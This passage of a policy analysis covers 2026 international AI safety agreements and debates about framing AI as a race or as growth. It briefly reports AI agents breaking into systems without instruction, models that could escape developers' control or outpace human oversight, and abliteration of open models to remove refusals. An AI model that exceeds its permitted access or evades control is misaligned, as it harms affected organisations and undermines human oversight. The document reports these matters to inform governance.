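In their most ambitious demand, the signatories want UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A threshold might be, for example, a model's ability to carry out a whole cyberattack without human help. Britain's institute already measures abilities of this kind, so the world mainly lacks a body with the authority to call a meeting about the results. Agreeing to "explore" the idea would not commit states to founding the institution, and the leaders set no deadline.

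Leaders of 20 states signed at the launch, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The 20 states included none of the five permanent members of the Security Council and only ten of the 28 countries that had signed at Bletchley. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues.

The Call nonetheless drew signatories from both sides of the divide that Washington wanted between its partners and China's. The president of Kazakhstan, which belongs to both Pax Silica and China's WAICO, signed it, as did the president of South Africa, which is also in WAICO. Kenya was the other African signatory at the launch.

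The signatories linked safety to access by asking for stronger oversight that would not widen the gap between countries. Their concrete offer is access to testing, which neither the American export programme nor China's open models provide, but they attached no funding to it.

### France's route to the Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron was not on the September list, but seven weeks later he hosted the Paris Call. At his 2025 summit he had announced nearly €110 billion of investment, and the summit statement did not address safety until its fifth paragraph. In June 2026 France hosted the G7 at Évian, where the leaders met the heads of frontier AI companies. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists that meeting among the efforts that prepared the way for it, alongside the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the Finnish-Norwegian Call.

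Macron again brought together governments and companies, as at Évian, and added researchers. About 50 people joined the meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, most of them by video. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Macron as saying that AI posed "real risks to our collective security".

The signatories in Paris made promises themselves, whereas the Finnish-Norwegian signatories mostly told others what to do. The developers' promises are the most specific. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits them to disclose what their models can do, where they fail and what risks they know of, and to build in ways of shutting a model down, "including during training and internal use". Covering training and internal use matters because several of the year's incidents happened in tests, before any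 customer had the model.

Governments, researchers and developers also agreed to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They gave particular weight to loss of control and to misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and keep them in a shared public repository. They want rapid alerts about incidents and a common way of classifying them. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers, including company employees.

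Open models were still an awkward subject, as they had been at Bletchley, where France defended them. In the Paris Call, developers "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, which means editing an open model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. In the same sentence, they say they want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development. They do not say what a developer should do when the two aims conflict. The companies that signed included Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which both publish open models.

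The Paris Call begins by describing AI as an unprecedented driver of economic progress, and its stated ambition is "safe adoption". The signatories want clear, predictable regulation and liability rules that give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development". Von der Leyen had argued in Paris in 2025 that people must trust AI before they will use it, and Macron based the declaration on the same reasoning. France had changed the subject of its AI diplomacy more than its preference for non-binding agreements. It had opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023, and the Paris Call is not binding either.

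Macron went further in a video message to the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, arguing that countries should have to agree to the Paris principles to gain access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That would make a voluntary text a condition of market entry, like the requirements for high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act. But France shares its market with 26 other countries and could hardly impose this condition without an EU law. The published list of participants on 9 November included no EU officials, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

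### Who signed in Paris

The first lists of signatories differ. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies and four research or civil society groups, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's organisation. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, has nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

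The Dutch ministry may have listed everyone who attended, including those who did not sign. Al Bayan's report names the eight leaders who took part alongside Macron, and they match the Dutch list, but it gives the same six signatories as Canada does. Stanciuc also counted six signatories on the evening of 10 November.

The French and Dutch versions also differ slightly in wording from the Canadian one, which leaves "verification" out of the urgent priorities. Verification is the hardest part of any agreement between rivals, so the text may have become a little more demanding during the day.

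The count rose quickly afterwards. Global Issues reported a count of 17 states and ten developers on 20 November, and on 23 November Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

### Bridgetown and the countries that buy AI

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, hosted the Bridgetown summit on 23 November. Mottley is best known abroad for arguing that small states should help design the response to climate change, which harms them though they did little to cause it. She made a similar case about AI. Gill told Goldberg that safety debates usually centre on the few countries with frontier laboratories, but that AI can cause harm wherever people use it without safeguards or knowledge of local conditions.

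To show how unequal the protection is, Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to cyber incidents and similar emergencies, while low-income countries have six. A model developed in California can cause problems in a country that has no such team.

Mottley was blunter about who should pay, agreeing in a public conversation with Guterres that a laboratory should compensate a Barbadian bank if one of the laboratory's agents hacked it. She also wanted a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said. She would put safety in the sales contract, whereas Macron would make it a condition of selling in a market. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company might prefer to lose the sale, but a clause shared by all the Caribbean states would be harder to refuse.

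The hosts had not planned a negotiated text. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the hosts used the Call to Action to urge governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed regional pools of advanced chips that several countries could share. They also wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, similar to what Finland and Norway had asked for.

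Guterres made the main proposal on safety, a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework that he wanted member states to develop within a year. It would cover common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. Gill explained that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and countries could use it to build their own safety bodies. *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, reports that Guterres expected national approaches to differ but wanted their assessments and terms to be comparable.

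To finance the capacity-building, he had proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, the target is about $3 billion in initial pledges, and the hosts named no donors. Divided among a hundred countries, $3 billion would give each $30 million, less than half of what Britain's testing institute costs in a year. That could still pay for a small team and a shared regional laboratory.

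Testing was also the issue on which the Bridgetown summit brought safety and access closest together. Just before it opened, the UN's scientific panel published a brief on the value of testing models in a country's own languages. Models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, so the same tests can serve both safety and access.

Military AI was off the agenda, as it had been at the earlier AI summits, but Guterres repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Negotiators in Geneva had just extended their talks on such weapons to 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung. Guterres's term ends in December, so others will have to carry out the framework. He told reporters he would advise his successor to give special attention to controlling AI, Mediafax reports.

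| | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Paris Call | Bridgetown Call to Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September | 9 November | 23 November |
| Addressed to | Companies; governments and regional organisations; UN members | The signatories themselves, including companies | Governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations |
| Main demands | Testing before release; shared incident reports; a possible international institution | Common evaluation; shutdown mechanisms; early warnings | Investment in capacity, alongside Guterres's proposed risk framework |
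| Link to access or growth | Oversight without a wider gap between countries | Safety as the basis for adoption | Computing power, skills and local testing |
| Backers at launch | 20 states and the European Commission | Six states, ten companies and four other groups, by Canada's list | The hosts; no list of signatories |
| Backers later | 32 states and the Commission, 20 November | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, 23 November | Open |

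### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China had both signed at Bletchley. Neither was on the Finnish-Norwegian list at the launch, and neither signed in Paris.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the Paris discussions, and Washington planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown. In September, President Trump had brought technology companies together to accept a voluntary code of conduct on safety. Four days before the Bridgetown summit, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The American position was thus that companies should promise restraint to their own government, and that the United States should work with only one foreign partner, China, through the new channel for incidents.

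Chinese experts were expected in Bridgetown. The demand for human control is unlikely to have kept Beijing from signing, since Xi Jinping uses nearly the same words. China may object more to giving independent evaluators deep access to its companies' models, or to signing a text that others drafted. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to Guterres's framework.

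The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in Paris even though their government did not, so they have promised shutdown mechanisms and disclosure whatever Washington decides. Google and Meta did not sign, although both had joined the Seoul commitments in 2024. Companies also cannot replace a government when one state needs to warn another. An alert system without the two countries that build most frontier models would miss many of the most likely alerts.

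### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain, which had started the series of AI summits, was not on the September launch list. Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister since July, planned instead to promote global AI rules through the G20, whose presidency Britain takes over for 2027. Two days after the launch, Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that Burnham wanted governments, not technology companies, to make the biggest decisions about AI.

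Burnham joined the Paris meeting on 9 November and offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. According to Libnanews (2026), his office's account linked cooperation on risk to AI's promise in treating cancer and dementia. The lists of signatories conflict, so it is uncertain whether he signed that day. Governments had nothing to sign at Bridgetown.

His full plan came on 30 November, before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham urges nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. The compact would rest on four guardrails, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping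 Point'* sets them out:

- People can tell when a system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how well companies manage those risks.
- The public benefits, especially in science and medicine.

Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute. Its officials wrote that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that AI improvement without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report, quotes their conclusion that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The officials "remain highly uncertain" about this, but they found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

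He also made a security argument. Days earlier, a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he told the committee that the attackers had apparently used AI. Investigators had not established who was responsible. He said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase could come from organisations looking harder for signs of AI. Criminal attacks and models that escape their developers' control need different remedies, and Burnham's first guardrail deals mainly with escaped models.

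Most of the guardrails repeat what the Paris signatories had accepted three weeks before, but Burnham wants to bring them to the G20, which includes the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Its leaders work by consensus, so Trump could block any rule he regarded as global regulation. He might find a compact about human control easier to accept if it left each government to supervise its own companies.

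The timetable is slow for a danger that Burnham calls a tipping point, and he acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit to act. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. The UN's second Global Dialogue follows in New York in May 2027, and Switzerland hosts an AI summit in June. Guterres's one-year deadline for the risk framework would fall in the week of the Manchester summit, so the two texts could support each other or compete for the same officials' time.

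Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that British ministers want international agreement before they introduce dedicated legislation, although members of Parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home. Labour first raised the idea of such a law in July 2024. There is a case for waiting, since most of the developers are American and a British law would reach only part of what they do. But the Paris signatories rely on "competent national authorities" to set and oversee safety standards, and an authority needs legal powers to do that.

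### Objections and replies

CeSIA, a French group that works on AI safety, said that the Paris Call is too weak to be effective. Stanciuc, who reports the criticism, points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The Seoul companies had at least each promised to define their own risk thresholds and not to release a model that crossed them. According to Libnanews, the Élysée announced no timetable or sanctions. The developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that already admits a few chosen testers could reasonably claim to comply.

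The best argument for a voluntary text is that it can still make a breach visible. If companies publish test results in the same format, outsiders can see who has published nothing. An employee who knows that a laboratory has no working shutdown mechanism can point to the company's signature when going to a regulator or a journalist. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how anyone will enforce the promises and notes that the declaration remains open to new signatories. More signatures would widen its coverage but would not create a penalty. Macron's proposal on market access would create one if the EU or several large markets adopted it. Until then, CeSIA's description is accurate.

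Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch had objected to the Finnish-Norwegian Call, saying that Europe should first enforce the law it has. This is a good argument for European governments because the AI Act's duties for the most capable models already cover much of what von der Leyen and the other leaders asked of companies in September. Enforcing those duties would also produce test methods and incident reports that other countries could use, and it need not delay negotiations.

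His argument works less well outside Europe. Most countries behind the three texts are not EU members, and many have no comparable law to enforce. He also suggested using the laws against computer attacks, but prosecutors normally have to show that a person meant to break in, and in the incidents that alarmed leaders the agents broke in without being told to. The Paris signatories recognised the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders", but did not say who that should be. The Barbadian bank in Mottley's example would therefore still have to find a court willing to hear its claim against a laboratory abroad.

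## Whether framing changes what governments do

Emmanuel Macron hosted a summit about AI investment in February 2025 and a meeting about AI safety in November 2026. France preferred non-binding agreements on both occasions, so it is unclear what the change of subject altered. Governments may act differently because of how they describe AI, or they may choose a description that suits decisions they have already made.

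### How words could change policy

One argument that framing matters is that it affects who attends talks. A government that treats AI as a safety problem sends scientists and officials who know about testing, while one that treats it as a trade matter sends negotiators. China sent a vice-minister of science to Bletchley Park, but trade negotiators led its AI talks with the United States in September 2026. Framing also affects which states attend. A shared danger gave Rishi Sunak a reason to invite China that a host building a partnership of trusted suppliers does not have.

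The people who attend then choose among the remedies they know. In June 2026 American officials treated a flaw in Anthropic's new models as a national security matter and used export law, even though that law restricts only foreign users.

In theory, framing also makes some promises harder to break. A prime minister who has told the public that AI could help someone build a weapon would be embarrassed to close the institute that tests for that risk, while one who has promised data centres would worry more about investors leaving.

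Natorski argues that if AI begins a new era, as official texts claim, past solutions seem out of date and special rules and bodies seem necessary. This may help explain why governments set up summits, a network of institutes and a new organisation in Shanghai when the OECD and the United Nations already existed.

Each step has another possible explanation. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was already running the trade talks, so the choice of ministry may have come before the framing. Export law was one of the few powers Washington could use quickly against an unwilling company. The claim that promises are hard to abandon looks weakest for safety. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), states agreed in Seoul to define thresholds of AI risk and decide how to respond to each. The Paris signatories dropped the subject nine months later,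 and no government appears to have faced consequences for it.

### How interests could choose the words

The rival view is that leaders describe AI in whatever way serves their existing goals. Countries with leading AI companies talk of markets and rivalry because they have products to sell and a lead to defend, while countries without frontier models ask for access to other people's models or for control over them.

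Xia describes the digital dialogue between the EU and China in September 2023, where the European side stressed the ethical use of AI and human rights, and pressed for fair treatment of its companies. The Chinese side stressed the opportunities that its digital economy offered Europeans. Each side chose language that suited its interests, as the EU had laws to promote and China had a market to offer.

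Public statements can also hide a government's main motive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a press column about President Biden's senior officials, who stressed ethics, misinformation and lost jobs in public. According to the journalists, the officials were "unusually blunt in private" that their decisions aimed to keep China from winning. If the column is right, Kamala Harris's broad definition of AI safety in London described only part of American policy. But the column summarises unattributed conversations, and the Biden administration did set up a testing institute and sign the Bletchley Declaration alongside China.

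The interest-based view has trouble explaining why countries in similar positions choose differently. France and Germany both depend on American chips, yet France distrusted Pax Silica and Germany was firmly in favour. Anyone can find an interest behind either choice afterwards. The view is a real explanation only if its proponents can identify the interest beforehand and predict the framing from it.

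### What counts of words show

Researchers have mostly studied framing by counting themes in official documents. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) covers 74 national strategies. Of these, 71 support AI research, 68 support ethical use, 61 aim to build national capacity and 59 aim for leadership in AI. Human rights appear as a goal in 23 and national security in only 15. Iluobe and Selvan found a similar pattern in the African strategies, which all discuss development but cover safety unevenly. Because 59 countries cannot all lead in AI, the leadership goal is probably a poor guide to what any of them will do.

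*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) reports that 95 per cent of strategies mention economic competitiveness, 65 per cent international collaboration and 45 per cent national security. The security figure is more than twice the 20 per cent (15 strategies) in the larger study. The two studies used different samples and coding schemes, and governments may cover military AI in separate security strategies, as the 2026 paper acknowledges, so neither figure reliably measures how much a government worries about security. The 2025 study does find that security goals are most prominent in strategies from the United States, China and aligned countries, which fits the view that a country's position shapes how it frames AI.

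Researchers have studied company leaders' language more closely. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, identified 19 heads, technology chiefs and investors at the most powerful AI firms, none of them Chinese. He then analysed 14 texts that seven of them published between 2017 and 2025, looking for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems.

Pérez-Urbina coded sentences as, for instance, predicting utopia, dismissing a concern or proposing a remedy other than technology. He counted each kind per 1,000 words, gave the more forceful kinds double weight and added them up into one score for the doctrine and one against it. A text's "adherence" is the first score minus the second. Its "balance" is the smaller score divided by the sum of both, so a perfectly balanced text has a balance of one half. A text with 10 points for the doctrine and 5 against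 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third.

The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the authors varied widely. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote the two texts that favoured it most one-sidedly, while Dario Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned strongly the other way. Ten of the 14 texts both described a near-utopian future and claimed that technology drives progress. Many authors acknowledged risks, but often only to introduce a proposal for more technology. After the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, the authors moved further apart and the doctrine became more common overall.

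The timing does not suggest that governments simply repeated what executives wrote. In 2023, governments' language grew more worried while executives became more enthusiastic on average. Governments' language then moved towards opportunity about two years later. Pérez-Urbina makes no claim about effects on society, because measuring them would take different methods. Seven authors are also too few to represent an industry.

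### Race language

Scholars have worried most about descriptions of AI as a race between countries. In an early warning, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the story of a race from an actual race and said the risks included cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) adds that a race makes technical precautions less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, describes the race wording as increasingly prominent over the previous five years despite such warnings.

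Whether the race is real remains disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's later view that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing America to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh also helped lead the World Internet Conference report that criticises American export controls, so some readers in Washington will discount his view. But Samm Sacks, an American analyst at the think tank New America, made a similar point about how people invoke China. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," she said in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

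Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, takes the opposite view, calling the contest the defining technological rivalry of a generation and comparing its urgency to that of the nuclear arms race. The evidence best supports a position between these two. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a name for the whole competition, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, but accept that the competition could include an arms race in military uses. China's plan to be a leading AI power by 2030 and the American chip controls are real, but a Chinese race to superintelligence is much harder to document.

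Describing AI development as a race may also help to cause one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China might feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that the framing changes how officials, companies and the public in both countries understand US-China relations, and increases mistrust.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines the effects of describing AI development as a race, rather than whether the race is real. He argues that governments have accepted a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He rejects all three assumptions on which this belief depends.

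- A lead lasts. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months.
- Rules slow innovation. He answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment.
- Speed brings more security than oversight does. He thinks deregulation gives hostile states better tools for propaganda, spreads knowledge of biological weapons and, in the long run, leads competitors to release systems that nobody can control.

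If every government accepts the sacrifice, all of them end up less protected, which is the meaning of Abiri's title.

He has plenty of evidence that people use the language of a race to argue against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. OpenAI told the White House that state laws on AI could undermine national security. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on such laws, and the ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. His evidence from China is that officials dropped a licensing requirement from the draft of the July 2023 rules on generative AI.

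This is weaker evidence that the language changed the outcome. The American ban did not become law. The Chinese rules still require security assessments and strict content controls, and Abiri admits that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts. Companies also lobby against regulation in industries where nobody talks of a race. His argument about innovation relies partly on research into environmental rules, which may not apply to AI.

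Concern for national security can also produce more control. The American hold on Anthropic's models, for example, was stricter than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. Protection seems to suffer when officials believe that speed will decide the outcome. Abiri considers a lead of a few months a poor reason to give up oversight, but even that lead can help defenders repair software before criminals get an equally capable model, provided somebody has tested the model first.

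### Experiments on wording

Experiments can isolate the effect of a message, unlike word counts. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American opinion, describes an experiment in which all respondents were told that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles. The first urged America to stay ahead, the second quoted Elon Musk to warn that the race could cause a catastrophic war, and the third gave the same warning but cited the physicist Stephen Hawking to appeal to common humanity. Only the Musk version made a clear difference, reducing agreement with more investment in military AI by 27 per cent.

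The nationalist message may have failed because the introduction had already told all respondents, including those who read no article, that a race was beginning. The experiment therefore compared arguments about a race and did not test the word "race" against neutral wording. Many respondents saw no contradiction between rivalry and cooperation. Of those who wanted to cooperate with China, 29 per cent also wanted more military investment, roughly the position Bessent defended in 2026.

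Lee, Larsen and Wu came closer to testing Abiri's mechanism in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*. They found that reminding Chinese internet users of the AI competition with the United States, or of American sanctions on Chinese companies, made them more willing to share personal data, and so to give up some of their own protection. But a person's choice about their own data is very different from a state's choice about law.

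Being in a race affects how people behave, whatever anyone calls it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe development was faster and paid more, but built up a private risk of up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Appetite for risk alone did not explain the unsafe choices, which were also driven in part by the opponent's behaviour, early habits and the fear of falling behind. Everyone faced the same competition, so the experiment does not show that describing a situation as a race would have this effect where no race existed.

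Voters do not seem to be the source of the growth framing. In December 2025 Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between two invented policies at a time. The policies differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Policies that put safety first had a 12-point advantage over those that put innovation first, about four times the effect of either of the other features.

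In China the preference for safety was small enough to be due to chance. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, Americans had no clear preference between the two, and people in the other five countries favoured international rules. The Chinese and American publics, whose governments lead in AI, thus resemble their governments on this point. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high income and professional jobs, the group most ministers and company heads come from, put less weight on safety than others did.

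A politician could honestly cite American polls in support of either an AI race or stricter rules, because the results depend on the question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that most Americans think leadership in AI is crucial, and concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's idea of a race. But when Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* made voters choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

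Alarm may not be necessary to win support for rules. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that respondents backed six proposed measures whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives.

All these experiments tested members of the public. A minister with classified briefings, advisers and an industry to protect may react much less to a change of wording, or may react more because the words come from an ally.

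### Four explanations of change

Governments' framing of AI has changed quickly since 2023. The cause could be a new government, the interests of whoever hosts the meeting, a country's position in the technology, or a shock. Each explanation fits some of the cases.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| New government | Washington refused to sign in Paris and renamed its institute within months of Trump's return | Macron changed the subject of French AI diplomacy without leaving office |
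| Host's interests | Britain promoted safety, France investment and India access | France hosted both the 2025 summit and the Paris Call |
| Position in the technology | American and Chinese leaders talk of leadership, while Kenya and Barbados ask for access or control | Positions moved slowly between 2025 and 2026, when the framing changed fast |
| Shocks | ChatGPT came before Bletchley, and the break-ins by AI agents came before the 2026 appeals | Washington and Beijing knew of the same break-ins but did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian or French texts |

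The French case is the most useful because the president, the country and its main AI company stayed the same. The break-ins happened in the meantime, so they are the most likely cause of the new subject. But the American hold on Anthropic's models may also have increased France's interest in shared testing. The British case is less useful because Andy Burnham took office in July 2026, within months of the break-ins. His campaign for global rules could be due to either the change of leader or the break-ins.

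A host's interests seem to affect which of its proposals survive. Before the 2025 summit, Macron's envoy, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest, a scheme to pay for computing power in developing countries, and a world AI organisation with binding standards, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The summit produced the Current AI foundation but no organisation with binding standards. This fits France's resistance to binding rules, although other governments might have blocked the idea anyway.

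A change in a country's position can also change its framing. France turned against binding rules for general-purpose models once it had Mistral AI to protect. This example supports the interest-based view better than most because the company appeared before France changed its stance.

Shocks alone can't fully explain what governments do, because governments have to interpret them. Western governments mostly responded to DeepSeek's model with calls to compete harder, while the agents' break-ins led to calls for control. Neither event dictated the response, so framing can still matter after a shock.

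Drafts, budgets and timing would provide better evidence. If a new government is the cause, texts that the same officials wrote just before and after the change of leader should differ. Switzerland's AI summit in June 2027 and Britain's G20 summit that November could test the other explanations. If hosts set the agenda, the two agendas should follow Swiss and British interests. If shocks shape it, both should concentrate on control while incidents continue and give it less attention when they stop.

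To show that framing itself affects policy, researchers would need a case where a government changed its words, and then its laws or spending, while its leaders, interests and circumstances stayed the same. Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute comes close, since the same ministers were in office before and after. The institute's published research mostly continued, which counts against a strong effect.

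### Growth and safety

Governments often deny that they have to choose between growth and safety, usually with the argument about trust that von der Leyen made in Paris. In their foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the ministers wrote that "there will be no adoption of this technology without safety". Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, made a similar point in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

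Some American conservatives agree. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that China can force people to adopt AI while America has to persuade them, which makes trust a strategic necessity. It cites surveys by the accounting firm KPMG in which three in four people said they would trust AI more if safeguards such as adequate regulation were in place. Abiri's claim that clear rules attract investment supports the same conclusion.

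These surveys record what people say would increase their trust, and many people began using chatbots before any law dealt with them. The argument is also stronger for some risks than for others. An accountant may refuse an assistant that invents figures or leaks client data, but is unlikely to ask if its developer has tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons. The need for trust gives companies a commercial reason to make products reliable and private, but much less reason to spend money preventing the rare disasters that the calls for control are about.

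The opposing case is that growth language crowds out safety even when no leader argues against it, because leaders have limited time and officials work on whatever has a deadline. The G7 leaders' 2025 statement fits this account, since it sets a deadline for energy but none for testing models.

The Paris Call of 2026 also presents AI as a source of economic progress, yet its signatories promised ways of shutting models down. Growth language did not prevent specific safety promises once leaders wanted them. Growth and safety conflict mainly when a precaution slows a company down or threatens its secrecy, for instance when testers want a release delayed or want access to a model that competitors would like to see. Texts that describe growth and safety as mutually supportive rarely say which should take priority in such cases. The companies' Seoul commitments are an exception, because they give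 the risk threshold priority over the release.

Safety work can also continue outside government while leaders talk of growth. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that Chinese institutions launched an AI safety research network the same week Washington was pulling back from Paris. In March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University to compare how their countries regulate frontier AI. Their governments were not then coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement, and researchers cannot order a company to hold back a model.
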